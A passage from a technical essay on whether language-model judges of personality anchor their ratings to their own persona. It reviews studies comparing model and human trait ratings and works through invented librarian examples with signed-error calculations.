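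Some of this shift could come from a habit of agreeing with whatever the questionnaire states. Salecha and colleagues tested this by rewording the items. The shift was 1.15 standard deviations when agreeing always indicated more of the trait and 0.54 when it always indicated less. A habit of agreeing should push these two results in opposite directions, so averaging them roughly cancels it and leaves a shift of about 0.85. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from a preference for desirable answers.

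*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) studied response bias, a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale regardless of the question, in 56 models. Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5 both to "I worry about things", which indicates neuroticism, and to "I keep my cool", which indicates the opposite. To estimate neuroticism, the method subtracts the second answer from the first, halves the result and adds it to the scale's midpoint of 3. The difference here is 0, so the model gets a 3 for neuroticism. The average of its two answers is 4, one point above the midpoint, so its response bias is +1. An anxious person who answered 4 and 2 would get a 4 for neuroticism and have no response bias.

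The same logic works for a whole group. If real differences in neuroticism dominate, people who agree more with the worried items will agree less with the calm ones, so the two averages will correlate negatively. The correlation was −0.82 among about 21,000 people but +0.68 among the models. Across the Big Five, Meyer and colleagues attribute 81–90% of the variation between models to response bias, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people.

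This is strong evidence against using questionnaires to decide which of two judges is warmer, but weaker evidence about how far assistants in general are from people. Suppose all 56 models were exactly one standard deviation more agreeable than the average person. Because they would not differ in agreeableness, response bias would explain all of the variation in their questionnaire scores, yet J would be +1 for each model.

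The models' trait estimates clustered near the middle of the answer scale. This seems to count against a large shared J, but a model that answers every question with the same number also scores exactly in the middle, and five of the 56 did this. The ten proprietary models had less response bias than the open ones, and on agreeableness and conscientiousness they matched the median person.

Using equal numbers of items worded in each direction would remove response bias from an estimate of J, but not the preference for desirable answers. Meyer and colleagues point out that this preference would appear as part of the trait.

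### Having people rate the judge's replies

Even an unbiased questionnaire would measure how a model describes itself. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that this can differ from how the model behaves. Johannes Eichstaedt, who worked on the social desirability study, suggests in Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025) that researchers could instead give models behavioral tasks or analyze the language they produce.

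For a trait judge, the best version of this is to have people rate the judge's own replies to the prompts the targets received. If the targets answer travellers at a ticket window, the judge should answer the same travellers. Its J may be close to zero for timetable questions and much higher when someone is about to miss a funeral, so a J measured in one kind of conversation may not apply to another.

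A basic procedure has five steps:

1. Choose about 40 of the prompts that the targets answered. Give each one to the judge in a fresh conversation, without mentioning ratings or personality, and save the reply.
2. Recruit at least 40 people from the population that will serve as the human norm. Have each of them answer ten of the prompts in the role that the targets had, and make sure that every prompt gets a similar number of answers.
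3. Remove names, formatting and phrases such as "as an AI", then shuffle all the replies together. Have several other people rate each reply for every trait, without telling them who wrote it.
4. For each trait, average the scores that each author received. Subtract the average for people from the judge's average, and divide by the standard deviation of the individual people's averages. The result is J.
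5. Repeat the calculation on random resamples of the prompts, authors and raters to see how much J varies. Predict a skew only on traits where J stays clearly on one side of zero.

Suppose the people average 50 for warmth with a standard deviation of 14, and the judge averages 71. Its J is then (71 − 50) ÷ 14 = +1.5. A harsh rater has little effect on J if every rater scores both the people's replies and the judge's, because harshness lowers both averages. The number of people matters more. With 40 people, the human average has a standard error of about 0.16 standard deviations, so the true J could easily be zero when the measured J is 0.2. Each person also needs to write several replies, because otherwise chance differences between replies would inflate the standard deviation and make J look too small.

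Using human raters in step 3 avoids two problems that could arise if the judge did the rating itself. A uniform shift in the judge's ratings would not change the difference between the two averages, but researchers would want to test whether the shift is uniform. Self-preference could also raise the judge's scores for its own replies.

Nguyen and colleagues' collection of workplace emails is close to this design because people and models responded to the same situations. The models' high empathy scores suggest that a chat model's J for warmth is positive in that setting, although a model assigned nearly all of those scores.

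Human raters may recognize an assistant's style even without the formatting, and their opinion of chatbots could affect the scores. The procedure also measures how the model behaves when it replies, while persona anchoring concerns the standard it uses when it rates. The position of the evaluator role suggests only indirectly that the two are close.

### Whether one measurement covers every judge

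Rating a judge's replies takes time and money. Doing it once for all assistants would save both, but it would work only if the assistants had nearly the same persona. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how similar they are, from small open versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

The researchers told each model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without revealing which it had chosen. The model then replied to an ordinary user prompt, and another model, GLM 4.5 Air, judged which trait the reply showed. From 25,000 such choices, they ranked about 150 traits by how strongly the model preferred them. They compared the rankings by rank correlation, which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

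Before any further training, the average correlation between the three models was 0.44. Qwen was more methodical and formal, Llama more colloquial, and Gemma more excitable, enthusiastic and even anxious. The researchers then trained all three on the same "loving" constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements describing a gentle and caring assistant. Afterwards, the average correlation was 0.87.

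This shows that training different models toward the same character can give them very similar preferences. Commercial assistants may not have converged to the same degree, because companies write their own specifications and use their own data, whereas these three models shared a constitution and a teacher. The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, also judged the traits, so the final figure may partly reflect how easily that model recognizes its own version of a loving assistant. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges may introduce bias and circularity.

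The earlier figure of 0.44 is arguably a better guide to commercial models, because Meta, Alibaba and Google trained the three models separately. But all three had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and larger assistants may be more or less alike. Rankings also cannot determine J, because two models could both rank "supportive" first even if one were slightly warmer than the average person and the other far warmer.

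In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) had four newer models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and two open models) choose which of two qualities a future update should improve. All four put pride last out of 32 qualities, but the share of comparisons that honesty won differed by 48.4 percentage points between the highest and lowest models. These are stated wishes, and a model might rank honesty low because it treats its honesty as already sufficient. The choices are also fragile, since nearly half of the clear ones flipped in two of the models when Yazan swapped the order of the options.

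For now, it is safer to measure J separately for each judge, and again whenever a company updates the model. Averaging several judges does not replace these measurements. If two fully anchored judges had J = +1.0 and J = +1.5 for warmth, their average score would still be almost 19 points too low.

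## How model ratings of personality compare with human ratings

Measuring J only shows where a judge could go wrong. To find out whether it does, researchers need to have people and the judge rate the same texts on the same scale, then compare their average scores for each trait. Persona anchoring predicts that a warm judge will rate warmth lower than people do, by about the same amount for every target, while assimilation predicts that it will rate warmth higher. The average of a representative group of people is a fair stand-in for the human norm because the warm and cold raters roughly cancel out.

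Most researchers who compare model judges with people want to know whether a model can replace human raters. They usually test this with a correlation, which can't detect a shift in the model's neutral point.

### What a correlation leaves out

Suppose a panel of people and two model judges rate four replies for warmth. The scores are invented.

| Rater | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Average | Correlation with people |
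|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 | 52.5 | |
| Judge A | 7.5 | 22.5 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 30 | 1.00 |
| Judge B | 38 | 37 | 68 | 67 | 52.5 | 0.88 |

Judge A scores every reply 22.5 points too low, as the fully anchored judge did in the earlier examples. Judge B scores each reply 8 points too high or too low, but its errors average out to zero. Correlation only measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so Judge A's correlation is perfect. A researcher who chose between the judges by correlation would pick Judge A, even though it rates nearly everyone as cold.

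The mean absolute error is the average size of the mistakes, regardless of direction. It is 22.5 for Judge A and 8 for Judge B, so Judge A is less accurate, but it would still be 22.5 if Judge A's scores had been too warm by the same amounts. The mean signed error keeps the plus and minus signs, and is −22.5 for Judge A and 0 for Judge B. Researchers need the signed error for each trait to test persona anchoring.

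### Twenty-five models, 151 people and three judges

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, by the independent researcher Juan Manuel Contreras, compares personality ratings from language models with ratings from people. Twenty-five models each answered 20 everyday requests five times, which gave 2,500 replies. One request was a question about the difference between a crocodile and an alligator. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the replies, but none of them rated a model from its own company. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies.

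People and judges rated their agreement with the same five statements on a five-point scale. The statement for guardedness, for example, was that the AI "held back from fully engaging with what was asked". The 25 models also filled in a questionnaire about their own behavior on the same five traits. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | Judges and people | Self-reports and judges | Self-reports and people |
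|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (fits the user's situation) | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Deference (withholds its own judgment) | 0.25 | 0.14 | −0.10 |
| Guardedness (holds back) | 0.63 | −0.11 | −0.14 |
| Boldness (takes an original approach) | 0.55 | −0.11 | 0.10 |
| Verbosity (gives more than the user asked for) | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The first column is decent evidence that judges and people see many of the same differences between models, except on deference, but it doesn't show whether they score at the same level. Contreras also reports each model's score as its distance from the average of all 25, calculated separately for people and for judges, so both averages are zero. Comparing the levels would require the raw ratings, which are public.

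For responsiveness, the judges' ratings correlated with the models' descriptions of themselves at 0.53, compared with 0.18 for people's ratings. This is odd because the judges saw only the conversations, never the questionnaires. If the two correlations were really equal, a gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time (p = 0.04). But responsiveness is one of five traits tested, and the difference would not be statistically significant after correcting for the other four tests.

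Contreras also tried a stricter test. If a single quality explained all three sets of scores, and it correlated with self-reports at *s*, with people's ratings at *p* and with judges' ratings at *j*, then self-reports and people's ratings would correlate at *sp*. Multiplying the other two correlations gives *sj* × *jp*, or *sp* × *j*², which cannot be larger than *sp* because *j* is at most 1. The correlation between self-reports and people's ratings should therefore be at least that product, 0.32, but it was 0.18. This suggests that judges' ratings and self-reports share something that people's ratings lack, though with only 25 models the shortfall could be due to chance.

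Noisy human ratings don't seem to be the whole explanation, since correcting for the noise raises the figure only from 0.18 to 0.26. Length, formatting and exclamation marks don't seem to be the whole explanation either, because the link between self-reports and judges' ratings remains after controlling for them. Contreras suggests that the models may have learned a common standard of what a helpful assistant sounds like.

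This would be a problem for anyone who uses a trait judge, but it is different from persona anchoring. The 0.53 relates the judges' ratings to the targets' self-descriptions. Persona anchoring concerns the judges' own trait levels, which play no part in the calculation, so even full anchoring would leave every correlation in the table unchanged. A common ideal would also affect scores differently, because models that resembled the ideal would score high on responsiveness, while an anchored judge would rate models that resembled itself near the middle.

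The pattern does not extend to guardedness, where models' self-reports track neither the judges' ratings nor people's. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. Judges and people agreed more on guardedness than on any other trait, with a correlation of 0.63. But the judges could still have rated all 25 models as less guarded than people did, as anchoring would predict if the judges themselves were cautious.

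Model judges and people can agree moderately while relying on different cues, as with verbosity. The judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with the rated model's average word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. This kind of error varies from one rated model to another, so no single correction to the scores would remove it.

### Six judges and a trust game

Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring a Gamified Personality Assessment Method through Interaction with LLM Agents*, report the direction of judges' errors. They had 42 university students play a game in Chinese against five chatbots, each prompted to be extreme in one of the Big Five traits. In every round, the student and the chatbot talked, then independently chose whether to cooperate or defect. Students earned the most points by defecting when the chatbot cooperated.

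After the student completed six rounds with each chatbot, six models scored the student from 1 to 5 on all five traits. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-v3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.4, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.5-Plus. The prompt described high, medium and low scorers and labelled the range from 2.8 to 3.2 "Average", without specifying a population. Zhang and colleagues compared the scores with the students' own answers to a standard questionnaire.

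The next table compares the errors with two sets of predictions. The values of J come from GPT-5's questionnaire answers in the previous section. They are only a rough guide, because models rate themselves too favorably on questionnaires and GPT-5 was not one of the six judges.

| Trait | GPT-5's J | Contrast predicts | Assimilation predicts | The six judges' error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +1.08 | Too low | Too high | Too low |
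| Conscientiousness | +1.56 | Too low | Too high | Too high |
| Extraversion | −0.09 | About right | About right | Roughly balanced |
| Agreeableness | +0.85 | Too low | Too high | Too low |
| Neuroticism | −1.06 | Too high | Too low | Too low |

The extraversion ratings fit both contrast and assimilation, so they don't help distinguish the two. The openness and agreeableness ratings fit only contrast, while the conscientiousness and neuroticism ratings fit only assimilation. A general good impression of the students explains the ratings no better than assimilation does, because it would also have raised openness and agreeableness.

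Conscientiousness is the hardest result for persona anchoring to explain. It has the largest J in the table, so contrast should have lowered its ratings the most. Instead, overestimates made up more than 80% of the total error, even when the judges read all five conversations. If this share holds for GPT-5.4, whose mean absolute error was 0.56 points, its average score was between 0.33 and 0.56 points too high. That is about half to three-quarters of a standard deviation in the human data used for the previous section.

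Zhang and colleagues think that training models to give socially desirable answers may have raised their ratings of conscientiousness and lowered their ratings of neuroticism. They attribute the other two errors to a lack of evidence. The game gives players little chance to show imagination, and a player may cooperate out of kindness, caution or calculation.

If a judge has little evidence, it may also stay near the middle of the scale. In the same human data, people average 3.98 for openness and 3.66 for agreeableness, so a judge that defaulted to 3 would underestimate both, whatever its own personality. This would not explain conscientiousness, for which people average 3.55. The game might explain it, because one student's longest remark in thirty rounds was a calculation of point differences, and a judge could easily read such a remark as deliberate and disciplined. Both explanations are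 conjectures.

The signed errors are also a problem because they compare observers with self-reports. Someone who thinks of themselves as kind may still defect in a game that rewards it, and a human observer might then rate them as less agreeable too. The study had four doctoral students in personality psychology rate the players from the same records, which is a much better comparison for a trait judge. However, it reports only absolute errors for these ratings, so the models could have been too harsh, too generous or inconsistent by the experts' standards. GPT-5.4's average error was between 0.72 and 0.84 points, depending on the expert, compared with 0.61 against the self-reports. All six models came closer to the self-reports than to any of the experts.

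### Why averaging doesn't remove a shared shift

Researchers often average several ratings from one judge, or ratings from several judges. Averaging reduces random errors by a factor of the square root of the number of ratings, but it doesn't reduce an error that all the ratings share.

In the earlier examples, a fully anchored judge scored an average person 22.5 points too low. If its chance errors have a standard deviation of 10, averaging 25 ratings reduces the chance error to 2 points but leaves the shift at 22.5. The typical error, combining the two, only falls from 24.6 points to 22.6. The researcher would report a score of about 27.5, give or take 4, and would be more confident in the wrong answer than after a single rating.

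Copies of one model share the same k and J, so 25 copies are no better than 25 ratings from a single copy. Telling the copies to rate as a friend, a colleague or a relative would help only if those roles changed the neutral point.

The three judges in Contreras's study seem to have scored at similar levels, though they came from different companies and could have had different neutral points. Their guardedness ratings of individual replies had an average correlation of 0.83 and an intraclass correlation of 0.82. This version of the intraclass correlation, another measure of agreement, falls when raters score at different levels, so the small gap between the two figures implies that the judges' averages were close. If differences in level explain the whole gap, the three averages varied by only about 0.13 standard deviations of the ratings. For boldness, where the gap was largest, the same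 calculation gives about 0.36. Agreement between the judges doesn't show whether people would score at the same level.

The trust game provides a real example of an error that averaging doesn't remove. When GPT-5.4 read one conversation per student, its mean absolute error for conscientiousness was between 0.69 and 0.77 points. With all five conversations, the error fell to 0.56, but most of it was overestimation. More evidence did help with individual students. One student reported being fairly neurotic (3.62). Judges' scores from single conversations ranged from 1.80, against the agreeable chatbot, to 4.30, against the extraverted one. The score based on all five was 3.80.

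### A lean towards "warm"

A contrast effect would lead a warm judge to call too many people cold. Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, found the opposite tendency. They told three small chat models to write messages that users with certain traits might send to a chatbot. A "caring, unintelligent" user, for example, asked for help with a new laptop in badly spelled English. Each model then read its own messages in a fresh context and labeled the writer positive or negative on warmth and on competence.

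The researchers asked for the model's impression in two ways. In one, the user sent the message as the first turn, then asked for the model's impression of "me". In the other, the model gave its impression of the author of a quoted text. The table shows how often the label matched the trait the model had been told to portray.

| Model | Warmth of "me" | Warmth of the author | Competence of "me" | Competence of the author |
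|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 48% | 62% | 52% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 52% | 81% | 52% | 65% |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 48% | 74% | 57% | 61% |

When the question was about "me", the models did about as well as chance, which Deas and McKeown attribute to a strong tendency to answer "warm" and "competent". That explanation closely fits the scores, since a model that always gave the positive label would be right about 48% of the time on warmth and 52% on competence, the shares of messages in the full dataset that portray a warm or competent user.

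Versions of the models without instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests, also had low accuracy but did not consistently lean towards positive labels. This suggests that post-training produces or strengthens the lean, as persona anchoring would require. However, a positive lean fits assimilation or general positivity rather than contrast.

Politeness may explain the positive lean more simply than assimilation does. A user who asks what the model thinks of "me" will read the answer, and people are also reluctant to tell someone directly that they seem cold. Trait judges normally rate a third party, and the models were more accurate on every comparison when they did the same. Deas and McKeown describe the models' reported impressions as typically leaning positive, especially in the first person, so the third-person results are weaker evidence for assimilation. All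 three models are also far smaller than the judges in the other studies.

The models could tell warm and cold messages apart better than their answers suggest. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the models' internal activity, and the probes identified a message's intended warmth 80–90% of the time. A judge's reported score can therefore be badly skewed even when its internal activity reflects the difference. But the probes do not locate the judge's neutral point, because the researchers' labels set the line between warm and cold.

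Four human annotators also read some of the messages in pairs and chose the warmer or more competent one. Their choices matched the intended traits well, especially for warmth. But a choice between two messages, like a correlation, isn't affected by a shift that applies to both.

### How a judge scores an unmodified assistant

The clearest evidence against full anchoring comes from *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which had a different purpose. The researchers changed a chat model's personality by adding trait vectors to its internal activity as it wrote. GPT-4.1-mini, the judge that Geng and colleagues used, scored how strongly the replies expressed each trait, from 0 to 100. It also scored replies written with no vector added, when the model was in roughly its usual state.

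| Opposite traits | Score for the first | Score for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Compassionate and self-interested | 90.8 | 7.7 |
| Dependable and careless | 93.5 | 2.8 |
| Calm and nervous | 96.1 | 13.0 |
| Inventive and consistent | 63.3 | 51.1 |
| Outgoing and solitary | 45.4 | 30.5 |

A fully anchored judge should score a target much like itself near 50. At the earlier examples' 15 points per standard deviation, a compassion score of 90.8 would mean that the model was 2.7 standard deviations more compassionate than the judge, which is an implausible gap between two chat models. GPT-4.1-mini evidently treats an assistant's usual manner as very compassionate, dependable and calm, much as Gemini 3 Flash treated model-written workplace emails as very empathetic.

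The result doesn't rule out partial anchoring. With k = 0.5, a judge would still score another assistant above 50, and without human ratings nobody can tell whether 90.8 should have been 85 or 97. The questions were also meant to bring out the trait. The judge had a rubric for each trait, so it may have relied less on its own standard, as with the emails.

Deliberately self-interested replies should be a more sensitive test, because an agreeable judge that rated replies by contrast with itself would exaggerate their selfishness. When Feng and colleagues added the self-interest vector at double strength, the score rose only to 20.8, while the equivalent scores for carelessness and nervousness were above 96. They conclude that safety training made the model resist becoming selfish, which is plausible, but a generous judge that overlooked selfishness would have produced the same low score. Human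 ratings of those replies could distinguish between these explanations.

Feng and colleagues recognized the risk of circularity and compared their model judges with human experts. Any such comparison needs a separate average for each trait, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose, to use invented numbers again, that a judge more agreeable than most people takes 12 points off every compassion score. It would presumably also add 12 points to every self-interest score, because it is less self-interested than most people.

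| Reply | People | Anchored judge |
|---|---|---|
| Very compassionate, scored for compassion | 90 | 78 |
| Fairly compassionate, scored for compassion | 80 | 68 |
| Slightly selfish, scored for self-interest | 20 | 32 |
| Hardly selfish, scored for self-interest | 10 | 22 |
| Average of all four | 50 | 50 |

The overall averages are identical and the correlation is above 0.99, yet every score is wrong by 12 points in the direction expected from contrast. A study that pooled opposite traits in this way could report nearly equal averages and an excellent correlation even if the judge was strongly anchored. Equal averages would be good evidence against anchoring if they held for compassion and self-interest separately, and if people found some of the replies clearly selfish.

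### What each comparison can detect

None of these studies reports signed differences between model judges and human observers for each trait. Some of their measures can show more than others about a shift in level.

| Study | Measure | Can it detect a shift in level? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contreras | Correlation between judges' and people's ratings of 25 models | No | 0.25 for deference; 0.53 to 0.63 for the other four traits |
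| Contreras | Correlation of models' self-reports with each group's ratings | No | Responsiveness: 0.53 with judges, 0.18 with people. Guardedness: −0.11 and −0.14 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Signed error against students' self-reports | Yes, but self-reports may differ from what observers see | Conscientiousness too high; openness, agreeableness and neuroticism too low |
| Zhang and colleagues | Absolute error against four experts | Only as part of the total error, without its direction | 0.72 to 0.84 points on a five-point scale for GPT-5.4 |
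| Deas and McKeown | Match between a model's label and the intended trait | Partly, from which label the model overuses | Lean towards "warm" and "competent", strongest when asked about "me" |
| Feng and colleagues | Judge's scores for an unmodified chat model | Only a very large one, such as full anchoring | 90.8 for compassion, where full anchoring predicts about 50 |

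## What happens to blunt, cold and eccentric characters

Suppose a librarian has to refuse a visitor's request to renew an overdue book because another reader has reserved it. How warm or strange the refusal seems depends on the librarian's manner and on the judge's neutral point.

The examples below compare a judge that treats the average person as neutral (k = 0) with one that treats itself as neutral (k = 1). They use the earlier formula, with 15 points per standard deviation and the judge's own warmth at +1.5. The trait levels are invented, and the scores are untested predictions from the formula.

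Many judges also write a short reason for each score. The reason may not describe how the model arrived at the score, but it can help show what went wrong.

### Blunt characters

The blunt librarian replies:

> "No, someone else has reserved it. The fine doubles tomorrow, so bring it back today."

Suppose people would rate this reply one standard deviation below average for warmth and one above average for bluntness. The judge with the human norm gives it 35 for warmth and 65 for bluntness, which suggests someone a little brisk. If the anchored judge's neutral point for bluntness is one standard deviation below the human average, it gives the reply 12.5 for warmth and 80 for bluntness. Those scores suggest a hostile person, even though the librarian has just saved the visitor money.

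The error to look for in the judge's reasons is inferring motive from manner. "Answers first and does not greet the visitor" describes the text, but "is irritated with the visitor" adds a feeling that nothing in the reply expresses. A list of missing courtesies also suggests that the judge is comparing the character with an assistant, which would probably have apologized, sympathized and offered more help. A librarian with a queue might do none of these.

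A judge could also recognize that a blunt reply is harmless but still like it less. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) separate these two possibilities in *JudgeProfile*. They gave 21 language models 50,013 pairs of replies and asked which reply in each pair was better. In separate prompts, they asked which reply had more of each of 87 attributes, including warmth, directness and respectfulness. They call the attribute judgments "perception" and each attribute's weight in the overall choice "prioritization".

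In one pair, the user wanted to tell a business partner that the user's team would like to write the first draft of a contract. One reply was a long, courteous email, and the other was short and direct. All seven people found the long email warmer and the short one more direct, as did every judge that answered consistently. But the judges preferred the long email by 15 to 6, while the people preferred the short one by 4 to 3.

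A single vote would have reversed the human majority, so this is weak evidence that the judges favor warmth more than people do. The long email also stops mid-sentence, which may have put some people off. It is more detailed and more formal too, so the judges may have preferred it for reasons other than warmth.

Cao and colleagues asked people about warmth or empathy in three other pairs, and the results do not repeat the pattern.

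| What the user wrote | Warmer or more empathetic reply | Other reply | Judges who preferred the warmer reply | People who preferred the warmer reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request for help with a message about a contract | A long, courteous email | A short, direct email | 15 of 21 | 3 of 7 |
| A riddle about having all their lamps stolen | Sympathy and advice | A pun | 8 of 21 | 4 of 7 |
| A plan to watch *Batman Begins* | Good wishes and a question | Facts about the film | 9 of 21 | 5 of 7 |
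| A request for lessons from life | A reflection on learning from hardship | A one-line rule | 15 of 21 | 5 of 7 |

Across the four pairs, the judges chose the warmer reply 56% of the time, and people chose it 61% of the time. The judges did not consistently avoid directness. They preferred the more direct of two replies about swapping the meanings of "yes" and "no" by 14 to 7, and the more direct completion of a rhyme by 13 to 8. People also preferred the more direct reply in both cases.

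These are a few of 23 pairs that the researchers picked by hand, mostly because the judges disagreed about them, so they can't show how often judges and people differ. They do show that a single striking example is poor evidence of a general bias against blunt replies.

The full dataset provides better evidence about perception. When two judges preferred different replies, they still agreed on which was warmer 90% of the time, which was more direct 84% of the time, and which was more respectful 72% of the time. The lower agreement on respectfulness may matter for blunt characters, because a reader can see directness in the wording but has to infer respect.

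However, these percentages include only comparisons where both judges gave a definite answer that stayed the same when the replies were swapped. For warmth, that was about 16% of the comparisons between judges with different preferences. When Cao and colleagues used answers from a single order, judges agreed about attributes in general no more often than they agreed about which reply was better (both about 77%).

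### Why choosing between two replies hides the neutral point

Even if judges agreed perfectly about which reply is warmer, we could not tell from that where each judge puts the middle of the scale. Suppose the long email is at +2 for warmth and the short one is at +0.5.

| Email | Warmth | Judge with the human norm | Anchored judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and courteous | +2 | 80 | 57.5 |
| Short and direct | +0.5 | 57.5 | 35 |

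Both judges would choose the long email as the warmer one, and both would score it 22.5 points above the short one, so neither comparison distinguishes the judges. Only the individual scores show that the anchored judge rates the short email as cold, even though it is warmer than an average person's.

Preferences don't reveal the neutral point, because a judge can place it correctly and still give warmth a lot of weight when deciding which reply is better. Cao and colleagues estimated these weights from each judge's choices and found that Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave empathy more weight than correctness. Refitting the weights to match human preferences would change which reply wins but not the warmth scores.

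### Cold characters

An anchored judge gives all the coldest characters a score of 0, and it may also score ordinary reserve as coldness. The next three librarians give the same refusal, each more coldly than the last.

| Librarian | Reply | Warmth | Judge with the human norm | Anchored judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved | "Someone else has reserved it. Please return it today." | −0.5 | 42.5 | 20 |
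| Cold | "Someone else wants it. Why it's late doesn't interest me." | −2 | 20 | 0 |
| Very cold | "You can't keep it. I doubt you understood a word of it anyway." | −2.5 | 12.5 | 0 |

The anchored judge gives the reserved librarian a score of 20, the same score the other judge gives the cold librarian. About 31% of people are at −0.5 or below and about 2% are at −2 or below, so a score of 20 could describe either a very common manner or a rare one.

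For the reserved librarian, a reason that treats missing warmth as rejection, such as "shows no concern for the visitor", would be an error, because the reply contains "please" and nothing unkind. For the other two, the reasons may be more informative than the scores. If the judge's reason is indifference in one case and an insult in the other, its reasons distinguish the two replies even though it scored both zero.

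The wording of a scale can also cause a tie at the bottom, as it did for the polite refusal and the death threat in Nguyen and colleagues' study, so a tie does not prove anchoring. A researcher should check whether the instructions give the judge any reason to rate the tied replies differently.

A cold tone might also lower scores for qualities unrelated to warmth. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested, among other effects, whether a polite or empathetic answer might score higher than a blunt one with the same facts. They took good answers to 50 questions and made 11 altered versions of each, one of which changed the emotional tone. Six judges then scored the quality of every answer from 1 to 10.

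Almost all the alterations lowered the average score. Adding factual errors reduced GPT-4o's average from 9.12 to 4.00, while adding unnecessary words reduced it only to 8.78. Gao and colleagues plot the scores for tone but don't discuss them separately. They group tone with wordiness and other matters of style, and found that the judges were less sensitive to these than to more explicit changes, such as false or irrelevant citations.

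The study is a weak test of whether judges give warmer answers higher scores. The unaltered answers already averaged above 9 with GPT-4o, so a warmer tone could raise the average by less than one point. The researchers had also rewritten the altered answers until a GPT-4o judge gave them at least 9, which could have removed the versions whose tone lowered scores the most. A judge might also score the quality of a cold answer fairly but exaggerate its coldness.

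Gao and colleagues did find a shift in level unrelated to tone. When they replaced a one-line prompt with detailed criteria, the GPT-4o judge's average scores for the same answers fell by between 0.21 and 0.98 points. The largest drop would be about 11 points on a scale from 0 to 100, or half the size of the shift in the examples here. A low warmth score could therefore come from a strict prompt, and comparing judges that used different prompts would be misleading.

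### Eccentric characters

The eccentric librarian replies:

> "Alas, a rival has claimed it. Bring it back by six and I'll persuade the fines machine to forget your face."

Most people would probably notice the playfulness first. The librarian also seems slightly careless about the rules and slightly disorganized, but about as warm as anyone else. The next table gives invented levels for four traits.

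| Trait | Eccentric librarian | Judge | Librarian's difference from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 0 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Caution | −0.5 | +1.0 | −1.5 |
| Orderliness | −0.5 | +1.0 | −1.5 |
| Playfulness | +1.0 | −0.5 | +1.5 |

The earlier distance formula, extended to four traits, puts the librarian √(0² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.22 from the average person and √(4 × 1.5²) = 3 from the judge. If both judges give 20 points of strangeness per unit of distance, up to 100, the judge with the human norm gives the librarian 24 and the anchored judge gives 60.

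Playfulness accounts for two-thirds of the librarian's squared distance from the average person but only a quarter of the squared distance from the judge. The error to look for is therefore a description that gives equal weight to several small failings, calling the librarian unsympathetic, careless, disorganized and flippant when a person might have mentioned only the joke.

The single score also doesn't show the direction of the differences. A second librarian might differ from the judge by the same amounts in the opposite directions, with +3.0 for warmth, +2.5 for caution, +2.5 for orderliness and −2.0 for playfulness. This librarian is effusive, anxious about every rule and humorless. The anchored judge gives both librarians 60. The judge with the human norm gives the second one 100, because this librarian is about five units from the average person.

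Asking a judge which of two replies is stranger can reveal a shifted neutral point, unlike asking which is warmer. If the second librarian were slightly less extreme, the anchored judge would call the playful one stranger, while people would still say the opposite. A test could use many such pairs, each with one character close to the average person and the other close to an exaggerated assistant.

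Cao and colleagues' hand-picked pairs include two relevant examples, though neither tests for strangeness. In the first, the user greets the model as Obi-Wan Kenobi, a character from *Star Wars*. The model plays along in one reply and explains that it is an AI in the other. The people and the judges agreed that the playful reply was more creative and interesting. All six people who had a preference chose it, but the judges preferred the other reply by 12 to 9.

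Most judges chose the reply that sounded more like an assistant, but all three Gemma models and Kimi K3, the largest judge, chose the playful one. The majority's choice could reflect a preference for their own persona, or it could reflect training that discourages a model from claiming to be human.

In the second example, someone asked academics about their hobbies, and one answered, "Climbing, pottery, knitting, alcohol. Not necessarily in that order." Fifteen of the 21 judges consistently found this funnier than a more enthusiastic list of hobbies. Nine, including at least some of the same judges, consistently found it more harmful, presumably because it mentions alcohol.

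### Characters who pass as normal

The reverse error is harder to notice, because nothing in the results looks alarming. An over-warm and over-cautious librarian replies:

> "Thank you so much for checking, and please don't worry about the delay! Someone has reserved it, so it might be best to return it today, if you feel able to."

Suppose this librarian is at +2.0 for warmth and +1.5 for caution, and matches the judge on orderliness and playfulness. The table also shows the average person for comparison.

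| Character | Score | Judge with the human norm | Anchored judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-warm librarian | Warmth | 80 | 57.5 |
| Over-warm librarian | Caution | 72.5 | 57.5 |
| Over-warm librarian | Strangeness | 55 | 14 |
| Average person | Strangeness | 0 | 42 |

The anchored judge rates the average person as three times as far from neutral as this librarian. An auditor using this judge to find gushing or timid chatbots would miss many of them.

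The judge would probably give short, approving reasons, such as "a natural, professional tone". It would be an error to leave out that the reply reassures a visitor who asked a simple question and expressed no worry, and that it turns a necessary instruction into a suggestion. An auditor can check for this error by asking the judge to list every phrase the visitor did not need.

Feng and colleagues' judge gave an unmodified assistant a high compassion score, which is evidence against the strongest version of this error but not against a milder one.

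### When the text is milder than intended

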